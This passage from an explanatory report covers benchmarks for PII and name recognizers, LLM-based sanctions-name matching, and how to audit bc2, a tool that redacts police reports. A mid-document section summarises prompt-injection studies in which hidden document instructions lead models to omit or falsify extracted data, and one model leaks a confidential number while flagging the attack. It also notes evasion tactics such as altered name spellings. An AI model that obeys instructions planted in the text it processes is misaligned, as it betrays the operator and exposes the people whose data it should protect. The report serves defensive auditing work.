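| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio, which the researchers class as rule-based, had a recall of 0.23 on the least sensitive items and did much worse on the most sensitive ones. The other four systems did best on the most sensitive items.

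Much of Presidio's poor result probably comes from the choice of categories. Patterns for allergies or religious beliefs are hard to write, and a tool will not report something it has no category for. A company that needs to hide only names and card numbers would learn little from the 0.07. Privacy Filter has no category for religion either, and the researchers attribute much of its recall on sensitive items to its broad labels for identifiers and accounts.

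The artificial text may also make the language models look better than they are, because a language model wrote the records and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have stated people's religion or health unusually clearly. The sensitivity levels are uncertain too. Human checkers agreed on them 90.5% of the time, but most items share a level, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The checkers' agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

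The results by form of disclosure are more relevant to evasion. Presidio found 23% of items written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. An employee who abbreviated customers' names to get them past a filter would therefore be much less likely to succeed against either language model than against Presidio.

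In the benchmark's "obfuscated" category, Presidio's recall was 0.07, and the language models did worse than on partial items. This category is a poor measure of resistance to attacks because, along with text distorted by scanning, it includes placeholders such as "[NAME]", which a tool can ignore without exposing anyone.

### Small language models lose the advantage

In RedactionBench, whose 200 documents are longer and more realistic, the size of the language model made a large difference. Brynjólfsson and colleagues score each document roughly as follows:

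score = mandatory items covered ÷ (number of mandatory items + penalties)

Mandatory items are those a tool should always hide. The penalties are for blacking out harmless text and for covering only part of an optional item. A tool that fully covers eight of ten mandatory items and blacks out two harmless fragments would typically score 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The table shows the best average score for each kind of system.

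| System | Best score |
|---|---|
| Small language models trained for extraction or redaction | 0.45 |
| GLiNER recognizers | 0.47 |
| BERT-based recognizers | 0.58 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 |
| Large general-purpose language models with file-editing tools | 0.71 |

The small language models did worse than dedicated recognizers that were even smaller. Generating an answer therefore does not seem to be an advantage in itself, and the large models probably do better because they contain more knowledge and follow complicated instructions more reliably.

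The large models' results also depended on how they gave their answers. Brynjólfsson and colleagues had them edit the document as a file and recorded which characters they changed. This worked better than asking for a redacted version, probably because an edit has to refer to text that is already there.

On 48 of the documents, the large models averaged 0.81, while the combined decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77. That comparison may favour the models slightly, because language models drafted the labels for some of the longer documents before people corrected them.

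A dedicated recognizer is also hard to beat on familiar kinds of text. Garza and colleagues tested several systems on artificial texts, counting a mask of any type as correct. A BERT recognizer trained for the task had a recall of 0.982 and a precision of 0.907. The best language model, a trained version of DeepSeek, had nearly the same recall (0.981) and higher precision (0.973). GPT-4, which was given examples but not trained for the task, had a recall of 0.900.

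Zafar and Nowaczyk ran their test on spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Qwen had the highest F1 of the three on both clean text (0.921) and messy text (0.848). Its lead was largest on text with typos, where it scored 0.869. The model had presumably seen many misspelled words in training.

But Qwen found only 77.7% of the people's names in the messy text, while spaCy found 95.1%. Qwen returned an empty list for some chatty messages, even when the message contained a full name and an email address. In 14 of the 560 messy examples (2.5%), its answer was so badly formatted that the software couldn't read it. A product that treats an unreadable answer as "no personal data found" would release the entire text.

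Zafar and Nowaczyk conclude that Qwen fails to detect 21.3% of the personal data in messy text, but this overstates the risk for a tool that masks everything Qwen detects, regardless of type. Their scoring counts an item as missed if Qwen gives it the wrong type. Qwen labeled many of the "missed" credit card numbers as social security numbers, and it marked many of the "missed" towns as part of a longer address.

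None of these tests used a search that adapts to the model's answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also no longer their developers' strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

### Matching names against a sanctions list

Language models may also help with entity matching, the step where PiMRef and the sanctions screening at Apple and Bank of Scotland went wrong. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve. They tested matching rather than recognition, since the models received two names or two addresses and only scored how likely they were to refer to the same thing.

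The researchers took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a similar entry that should not, which made 2,756 comparisons. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co."

Four large language models produced 92% fewer false positives on average and detected 11% more true matches than the best fuzzy matcher, a program that measures how similar two strings are. The fuzzy matcher benefited from careful normalization, such as expanding "Ltd" to "Limited". Smaller models from the same four families produced 80% fewer false positives than the fuzzy matcher and also detected 11% more true matches.

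The drawback of the large models is that they are slow. They took about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds, a difference of over four orders of magnitude. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one customer against a list of 10,000 names would take 75 minutes, so in practice a bank would narrow the list with a faster method first.

Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade that does something similar. It accepts identical strings immediately, rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45 out of 100, accepts those above 98, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the large models' running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, although the researchers chose the two thresholds using the same data. An attacker could also disguise a name so that it scores below 45, and the cascade would then reject the pair without sending it to the language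 model.

The study's definition of a correct rejection is a more serious problem for security. The study treats "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a different company from the sanctioned "Mellat Insurance Company", but a sanctioned company might choose exactly that spelling to evade screening. A model that confidently rejects such pairs saves reviewers a lot of work but could also let the evader through. A bank can't tell from the names alone whether the two companies are the same, so it would need other evidence, such as an address or the owners' names.

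The study also leaves out the names of individuals, because many of those on the lists are phonetic spellings of names from other languages. Its results therefore don't show whether a language model would have caught the variant spelling that Bank of Scotland missed.

### Instructions hidden in the text

Hostile text can change a dedicated recognizer's scores, but the recognizer can still only choose from its fixed labels. A language model isn't limited to labels, and it receives the company's instructions and the customer's document as one series of tokens. It has no completely reliable way to distinguish the instructions from the text it is meant to analyse. If the document contains an instruction to leave out a certain name, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

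The attacker doesn't need to know anything about subwords or rare names. The instruction can also be invisible to human readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) surveyed web pages and found that about 70% of the instructions aimed at language models were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Reading the rendered page, as PiMRef does, would remove these hidden instructions but not visible ones.

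No published experiment appears to have measured how often such instructions defeat a redaction tool. In the closest study, *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models extract structured data from artificial industrial documents, such as safety sheets and shipping records. They hid instructions in the documents or added them to the end of the prompt, and counted how often the models complied.

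The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials overall and in 57.0% of those where the instruction was in the document, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who controls only the text. Both averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Success rates ranged from 10.7% against a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the five models were small open ones, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of them.

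Instructions to omit information are the most similar to hiding a name. Their success rate ranged from 27% to 78% depending on the task, but was only 5% with Claude. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded much more often, in 45% of trials with Claude and every trial with GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that these look like ordinary corrections, which a model should often accept. In a product that checks customers, the equivalent would be a note claiming that the name given earlier was a mistake.

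A model can also detect the attack and still cause harm. In one case, Claude flagged a suspicious section containing a confidential reference number but repeated the number in its warning. A redaction model that did this would leak the data it was meant to protect.

Instructions already on the web seem to be much less effective than those Watson and colleagues wrote. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, Khodayari and Acharya found that the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Watson and colleagues tailored their instructions to the task, as a serious attacker would, which probably explains part of the difference.

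Two other papers study related problems but do not answer this question. *SD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that redacts documents before a language model uses them to answer questions, which limits the damage from a hostile question. But its design assumes that the documents are harmless. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) includes named entity recognition in its test set, but the hidden instruction in its example asks for the name of the first month of the year. That would distract the model rather than hide a particular name.

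A company can limit the risk by also running a dedicated recognizer and letting the language model add masks but never remove any. If an instruction in a document then misled the model, the company would still have the recognizer's protection, but nothing more. The software can also send a document to a person when the model's answer is unreadable or contains a name that isn't in the text. Neither check would catch a well-formed answer that leaves out one name.

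## How should an auditor test a recognizer inside a product?

No recognizer or language model finds every name, so a company needs to know what its own product misses and what happens when it does. An auditor can work this out in seven steps:

1. Decide what the product is for and what each kind of error costs.
2. Map the path from the incoming text to the final decision.
3. Build pairs of tests that differ in only one respect.
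4. Measure how often the product fails on whole documents.
5. Confirm the suspected cause of a failure by changing it.
6. Test the surrounding software.
7. Disclose the problems, repair them and test again.

bc2, an open-source program that redacts police reports in California, is a good product to try this on. Its developers, Muskan Walia, Joe Nudell and Alex Chohlas-Wood, describe it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to make a first decision on each case without seeing anyone's race, so bc2 removes names and other clues to race from the report. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 instead of a dedicated recognizer, but an auditor would test both in the same way. Of California's 58 county offices, 29 reported using bc2, and prosecutors reviewed at least 119,030 cases with it in 2025.

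The steps also draw on IQT Labs' *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* (2023). The lessons come from the RoBERTa audit and from audits of FakeFinder, which detects faked videos, and SkyScan, which collects and labels images of aircraft:

- Include people with different kinds of expertise in the audit team.
- Audit a particular use of the model.
- Look beyond accuracy.
- Look for weaknesses in all the software around the model.
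- Look for limits that users don't know about.

IQT Labs found that data scientists tend to be biased in favour of AI models. In the SkyScan audit, a team member who knew hardware helped design an attack with false GPS signals that data scientists alone might not have thought of. A team auditing bc2 would want a prosecutor and a security specialist as well as someone who understands language models. IQT Labs also told its auditors to assume from the start that the product was flawed, which is probably harder for the people who built it.

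### What does each error cost?

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require offices to remove the stated race, names and skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses. A prosecutor reads the redacted report and decides whether the case should be charged, then reads the full report and makes the ordinary charging decision. A missed name spoils one blind review, but it reveals nothing that the prosecutor wouldn't see later. If the police released the same report to the public, the same miss could permanently expose a victim.

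For medical records, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* breaks the risk into three probabilities:

risk = chance of a missed identifier × chance that someone recognizes it × chance that this person can get the text

Some medical tools lower the second probability by replacing the names they find with realistic false ones, so that a real name they missed doesn't stand out. With bc2, the second and third probabilities are both close to 1, because the prosecutor always reads the text and a missed name is obvious among labels such as "[Victim 1]". Realistic false names would be a poor choice for bc2 because they could also suggest a race.

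Some misses matter more than others. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) tested a BERT recognizer on British reports of side effects from medicines. It missed at least part of a name in 13 reports. An expert judged that the missed text would directly identify someone in one report and could help identify someone in two others. In the other ten, the recognizer mostly missed things like initials. An auditor of bc2 could count missed surnames of suspects separately from missed names of police officers, which the state's rules don't cover.

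Removing too much also causes problems. The word "black" may describe a suspect or the getaway car. Fifteen offices told Walia and colleagues that some blind reviews could not go ahead in 2025, citing 1,138 cases in which bc2 had missed information about race and 751 in which the redacted narrative was hard to read.

The state requires offices to validate redaction software before using it and says they should monitor AI tools afterwards, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. The auditor and the office should agree on one before they see any results, such as no more than 1% of narratives still containing the name of a suspect, victim or witness. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the product achieved.

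Auditors should also ask who might want the product to fail. Police officers write most of the text that bc2 processes, and an officer who wanted the prosecutor to know a suspect's race could look for wording that bc2 misses.

### Following a report through the product

bc2 handles a report in five steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | Possible failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| OCR software reads the pages | It misreads or skips a name | Compare its text with a careful transcript |
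| GPT-4.1 copies out the narrative parts of the report | It drops a paragraph or includes a form field that states race | Compare its output with narratives that a person has marked |
| GPT-4.1 replaces names, race, descriptions and places with labels | It misses a name or hides useful text | Use reports in which every name is known |
| Software compares the redacted text with the original | It accepts a bad result | Give it deliberately bad results |
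| The office's case system shows the result to a prosecutor | It also shows the original report or the suspect's name | Log in as a prosecutor and open finished cases |

An auditor can sometimes find a weakness by reading the design, before running any tests. bc2's automatic check looks for text that the language model has changed outside the bracketed labels. It rejects the result if the changes exceed 10% of the characters, because the developers found that a much stricter limit rejected harmless edits such as "a" becoming "an". In a narrative of 5,000 characters, the model could change up to 500, which is enough to add or remove a "not". The check also can't detect missed names. It would presumably accept a narrative that the model returned completely unredacted, because none of the text would have changed.

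Long reports need separate tests. When a report is too long for one request to the model, bc2 keeps a list of the people it has already redacted and includes that list in the next request. A mistake in the list could affect the rest of the report, and a test that used only short reports would miss it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose bc2 misses a name in a badly scanned report written by a hurried officer. The cause could be the name, the scan or the writing. To test these causes separately, an auditor can take a report that bc2 handles correctly and change one thing in a copy.

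| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name matter? | A common English surname | A surname from another language |
| Does a double meaning matter? | "David" as a first name | "Will" as a first name |
| Does the layout matter? | The full name on one line | The name split across two lines |
| Does the scan matter? | A clean copy of the page | A faint copy of the same page |
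| Does the position matter? | The name near the start | The same sentence near the end |

Pairs also make small effects easier to detect. Suppose an auditor replaces one name in each of 1,000 narratives. bc2 finds both the original and the replacement in 930 pairs, misses both in 20, finds only the original in 40, and finds only the replacement in 10. Recall falls from 97% to 94%, and the evidence for a real effect is in the 50 pairs where the results differ. If the replacement made no difference, about 25 of those would go each way, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A split of 40 to 10 is more than four standard deviations from that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

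A language model can give different answers to the same text, so the auditor should run each version several times and check that the difference between versions is larger than the variation between runs of the same version. An auditor who tests 100 changes that have no effect will still get about five "significant" results at the usual 5% level, so any surprising result should be tested again on new reports.

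Prepared pairs test only the ideas the auditor had in advance, so the audit should also include a search that keeps changing a report until the recognizer misses a name. The search should have the same access and number of attempts as a real attacker.

### Why scores for single names mislead

A recall of 98% sounds excellent, but a prosecutor reads whole narratives. If the product finds each name with probability r, and a document contains n names, then:

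chance of missing at least one name = 1 − rⁿ

With r = 0.98 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

| Recall for each name | 5 names | 20 names | 50 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

To keep the failure rate at 1% for documents with 20 names, the product would need a recall of about 99.95%.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is usually wrong. A recognizer that misses "Villanueva" in the first paragraph is likely to miss it again in the third. Misses therefore cluster in fewer documents, so the formula overstates how many documents fail. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a tool finds 230 of the 250 names in 100 documents, a recall of 92%. If the 20 missed names are in 20 different documents,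 20% of the documents fail, compared with only 2% if they are all in two documents.

Misses cluster somewhat in real results. Meldau and colleagues' recognizer missed 24 of 179 words in names, and the misses fell in 13 (18%) of the 71 reports that contained a name. With an average of 2.5 name words per report, the formula gives about 30%. The difference is partly because some reports contained many more names than others, but repeated misses in the same report probably explain some of it.

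The best solution is to count failed documents. Scaiano and colleagues call the share of documents in which a tool finds every item "all-or-nothing recall". On a standard set of hospital records, a rule-based tool they tested found 79% of the names but found every name in only 36% of the documents. When they counted all direct identifiers instead of only names, ordinary recall rose slightly to 80%, while all-or-nothing recall fell to 19%. Counting more types of item can't raise all-or-nothing recall, because a document with a missed name still fails however many other items the tool finds.

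They also give a formula for combining several kinds of identifier:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − Π (1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

Here wᵢ is the share of documents that contain identifier type i, rᵢ is the all-or-nothing recall for that type, and Π means multiplying over all types. Suppose 90% of documents contain names, with an all-or-nothing recall of 0.95, and 40% contain phone numbers, with a recall of 0.90. The chance of a miss is then 1 − (1 − 0.045)(1 − 0.040), or about 8%. This again assumes independence, here between identifier types.

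### How many documents are enough?

If an auditor tests 300 documents and the product makes no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so an auditor would need about 3,000 clean results to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

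At the scale of bc2, a failure rate of 1% would have meant nearly 1,200 cases in 2025.

The calculation also requires a random sample of the documents that the product will receive. De Bourcy and colleagues likewise advise companies to test OpenAI Privacy Filter on their own kind of documents before using it. Three hundred versions of one sentence are closer to one test than to 300. The limit doesn't apply to documents chosen by an attacker, who has no reason to choose them at random.

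### The tests of bc2

Walia and colleagues built an unusually realistic collection of police reports by filing 819 public records requests. They received 4,879 reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. The reports were up to 168 pages long and included scanned, handwritten witness statements.

Many agencies had blacked out names before releasing the reports, which would have made any redaction tool look better than it was. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to find and exclude such reports. They also excluded narratives under 250 words, since these often contain no names. That left 1,067 narratives from 88 jurisdictions.

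Rereading all the narratives after every change to bc2 would have taken people far too long, so a second language model, also GPT-5.5, acted as a critic and looked for anything bc2 had missed. The table shows the share of narratives in which the critic's method found at least one name.

| Text | Narratives with a name |
|---|---|
| Original, with no redaction | 97.8% |
| bc1, the developers' program from 2019 | 95.5% |
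| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 before validation | 11.1% |
| bc2 after validation | 2.1% |

GABRIEL is an OpenAI research tool that normally replaces names with invented ones. Walia and colleagues used labels instead, so that the critic wouldn't mistake the invented names for real ones. bc1 used fixed patterns and a named entity recognizer. It performed badly partly because it needs adjusting for each police department, which the researchers didn't attempt.

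The results for whole narratives can be consistent with a typical recall score, even though they look much worse. If each narrative contained 20 names and misses were independent, a tool that found 95% of names would miss at least one in 64% of narratives. Under the same assumptions, bc2's 2.1% failure rate would correspond to a recall of about 99.9%.

The critic can make mistakes too, so the researchers had a person check a sample of its decisions. As a simplified example of their method, suppose the critic flags 5% of all narratives. In a random sample of 100, it flags six and the reviewer flags four. The critic's rate is two percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 3%. The real calculation also gives more weight to long documents, because they were less likely to be sampled.

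This is a sensible way to make a large test practical, but a person checked only 103 documents, and only 25 of those met the main test's minimum of 250 words. If 2.1% of narratives contain a missed name, there is a 59% chance that a sample of 25 contains no missed names. The human labels are therefore weak evidence about how many names the critic overlooked. The critic and bc2 also both use OpenAI models, which may miss some of the same names. The person checked the original text and bc2's output, but apparently not the other tools' output.

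Three other problems affect the comparison:

- Walia and colleagues built bc2, so they had an interest in the result and knew their own product best.
- They used the same 1,067 narratives to find bc2's mistakes and to measure the improvement. They acknowledge that this may make the final error rate look too low.
- OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to hide the names of private persons, while the critic also counted the names of police officers, which appear in most police reports.

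The difference in purpose probably explains much of Privacy Filter's 66.6%. The critic has instructions to record whether each name belongs to an officer, so the researchers could calculate a fairer figure by leaving out officers' names. This explanation doesn't apply to Presidio, which looks for any person's name.

The improvement in bc2 is too large for these problems to explain entirely. It left some clue to race (a name, a stated race, a physical description or a location) in 30.0% of narratives before validation and 6.7% afterwards. A fairer test would have divided the police departments into two groups at the start, used one to find mistakes and held back the other until the end. Dividing by department matters because reports from the same department often share a template.

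None of these tests involved an attacker. The 2.1% is an estimate of how often bc2 misses a name by accident.

### Does correct output achieve the purpose?

A product can follow its rules exactly and still not serve its purpose. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could guess an arrested person's race from the information left in 1,445 reports. They compared pairs of reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person, and calculated how often a statistical model would rank the pair correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

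With the full report, the model ranked 82% of the pairs correctly. With only the legally required redactions, it still ranked 70% correctly, because addresses and other details also carry information about race. bc2 also removes locations and more physical descriptions, which would lower the figure to 63%. These estimates assume perfect redaction, so they measure the effect of the redaction rules and don't account for bc2's mistakes.

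An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. When IQT Labs audited FakeFinder, it found that one of the underlying models, which had done well on accuracy in a public competition, was more than six times as likely to wrongly classify a video as fake if it showed an East Asian face as if it showed a White one. For bc2, an auditor should compare the miss rates for names of different origins. If the program missed mostly uncommon foreign names, the blind review would fail most often for the people it was meant to protect.

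### Confirming the cause

An auditor who sees a pattern in the failures can guess the cause, then test the guess by changing the system. The first version of bc2 often left in abbreviations such as "W/F" for a White woman. The developers suspected that the instructions to the model didn't deal with such abbreviations properly, so they added a rule about them, along with one about foreign-language text. The leaks fell sharply, but because the developers made more than one change, the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, an auditor should add one rule at a time, run the same reports again, and then remove the rule to see whether the failures return.

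Meldau and colleagues trained one recognizer only on hospital records and another on hospital records plus reports of side effects. Recall on new side-effect reports was 66% for the first and 87% for the second. All of the improvement was in words of three letters or fewer, such as initials. The first recognizer had therefore learned to find full names well, but not the short forms that people used in side-effect reports.

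In a product with several steps, the auditor can replace the output of one step with a correct version. If bc2 misses a name in a scanned report but finds it when given a perfect transcript, the OCR step caused the error. If it still misses the name, improving the OCR won't help.

*LeakageBench* used a similar breakdown for tools that black out parts of scanned pages. It attributed each exposed item to one of three causes: the OCR failed to read the text, the detector missed it, or the software drew the black box in the wrong place. Misplaced boxes were the most common cause for seven of nine tools that relied on OCR. A better recognizer would not have fixed most of the recorded failures.

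That result depends partly on a strict definition, though. A box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 75% of the area the two cover together. A box twice as large as the correct one could hide the name completely and still score only 50%, so the benchmark probably overstates how much text stays readable. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking whether the name is still readable on the finished page.

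### Testing the surrounding software

IQT Labs points out that attackers usually take the easiest way in. Its own team found a way into Jupyter while auditing a language model. For a redaction tool, the easiest way in may be to open the original file, so the auditor should check who can open it, how long the system keeps it, and whether error logs contain copies of the text. If the product produces PDFs, the auditor should also try to copy the text under the black boxes and read the file's hidden information.

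The auditor should also make each part of the system fail on purpose. If the language model doesn't respond, the product should hold the report back rather than pass on the original. Such failures are common in some places. Calaveras County recorded application errors in 345 of its 903 cases, while San Luis Obispo County recorded none in 10,737, so the errors may come from how each office set up the system.

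Many of the problems in the office records have nothing to do with finding names. In 3,680 cases, a blind review couldn't go ahead because the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. A perfect recognizer would not have fixed any of these cases, and there were more than three times as many of them as cases with missed information about race. Another 1,678 cases had a missing or incomplete narrative, which could be the fault of bc2 or of the original report.

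Users need to know the product's limits too. FakeFinder's models were trained only on face swaps, which put one person's face on another's body, so many of them missed other kinds of fake. According to IQT Labs, this would have been much less of a problem if the tool had been called a "face swap" detector. Similarly, a buyer could easily assume that a tool called Privacy Filter removes every name. An auditor can find such misunderstandings by watching someone use the product for the first time and asking them what they think it does.

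### Disclosure, repair and retesting

Fischer describes IQT Labs' protocol for security flaws, which its team followed with Jupyter. The team confirms the flaw, reports it privately, and gives the developers 60 to 90 days to release a fix before saying anything in public. It also requests an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

This works well for a flaw like the one in Jupyter, where a small code change fixed the problem for everyone who installed it. A weakness in a recognizer is harder to handle because many products may use the same base model, often in versions their owners have retrained, and nobody may have a complete list of them. Retraining can also take longer than 90 days and may only partly work. It makes sense, then, to give the developers the exact inputs that fail and to describe only the general type of weakness in public until most users have some protection.

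A repair can create new errors. Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to their recognizer, which raised recall from 87% to 88% but lowered precision from 55% to 26%. The rules caught one surname that the recognizer had missed, but they more than tripled the number of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the auditor weighted missed names against false alarms at the beginning.

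After a repair, the auditor should rerun the inputs that failed to check that they now pass, then estimate the error rate on new documents, because the developers have already seen the old ones. The auditor should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the language model, even if the company itself hasn't changed anything.

User reports are a useful addition, but they miss many mistakes. Walia and colleagues say that prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the police reports that bc2 processed in 2025. That figure appears to include 93,091 cases from Los Angeles, which gave no reasons for its failed reviews. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. A few small counties reported no incomplete redactions, San Luis Obispo reported them in about 0.02% of cases, and Contra Costa in 3.8%. The offices receive different police reports, but the difference is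 so large that some prosecutors probably record mistakes much more carefully than others.

### Should the test data stay secret?

IQT Labs spent several months on each audit and tested each product only once. Chadda and colleagues wanted to make such tests repeatable, so they proposed an Evaluation Authority, a trusted organization that keeps a collection of tests and runs them on any model a developer submits. *A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023) compares it to Consumer Reports, the American magazine that tests household products.

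The developer uploads a model or selects a public one. The Authority runs it on data that the developer never sees and returns only overall results. As a demonstration, Chadda and colleagues compared three downloadable recognizers on names from different languages, using a version of the test from the RoBERTa audit. After an incident, such as Facebook's failure to remove posts supporting al-Shabaab, investigators could turn the posts into a new test. Other companies could then use that test to choose a model before they had a similar incident.

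Keeping the test names secret encourages developers to fix a recognizer's general weaknesses. If they had the list, they could train the recognizer on those names and get a perfect score while it still missed similar ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

But developers also need to see what went wrong. If bc2's developers had learned only that it left a clue to race in 30.0% of narratives, they would not have known about the problem with "W/F". They found it by looking at examples, and it was probably easy to fix after that. Chadda and colleagues accept that secrecy may hide specific failures, but they consider this a reasonable trade-off for a test that stays valid.

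A company can get most of both benefits with two sets of documents collected in the same way. Developers can study every failure in the open set, while the auditor keeps the other set secret and uses it only for the final measurement. The auditor can also describe the types of failure in the secret set, or release a few examples and replace them with new ones. The auditor needs to limit how many versions a developer can submit, because a developer who tries hundreds of slightly different versions and keeps the one with the best score is still fitting the product to the test.

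Test documents are also harder to keep secret with a product like bc2. The Authority can run a downloadable recognizer on its own computers, but GPT-4.1 runs on a supplier's servers, so the documents would have to leave the Authority's control. A contract could forbid the supplier to keep them, but the Authority would find it hard to check that the supplier complied.

An Evaluation Authority is most useful for comparing models before a company chooses one. It wouldn't discover that a case system shows the suspect's name next to the redacted report, so the company would still need to audit the finished product.
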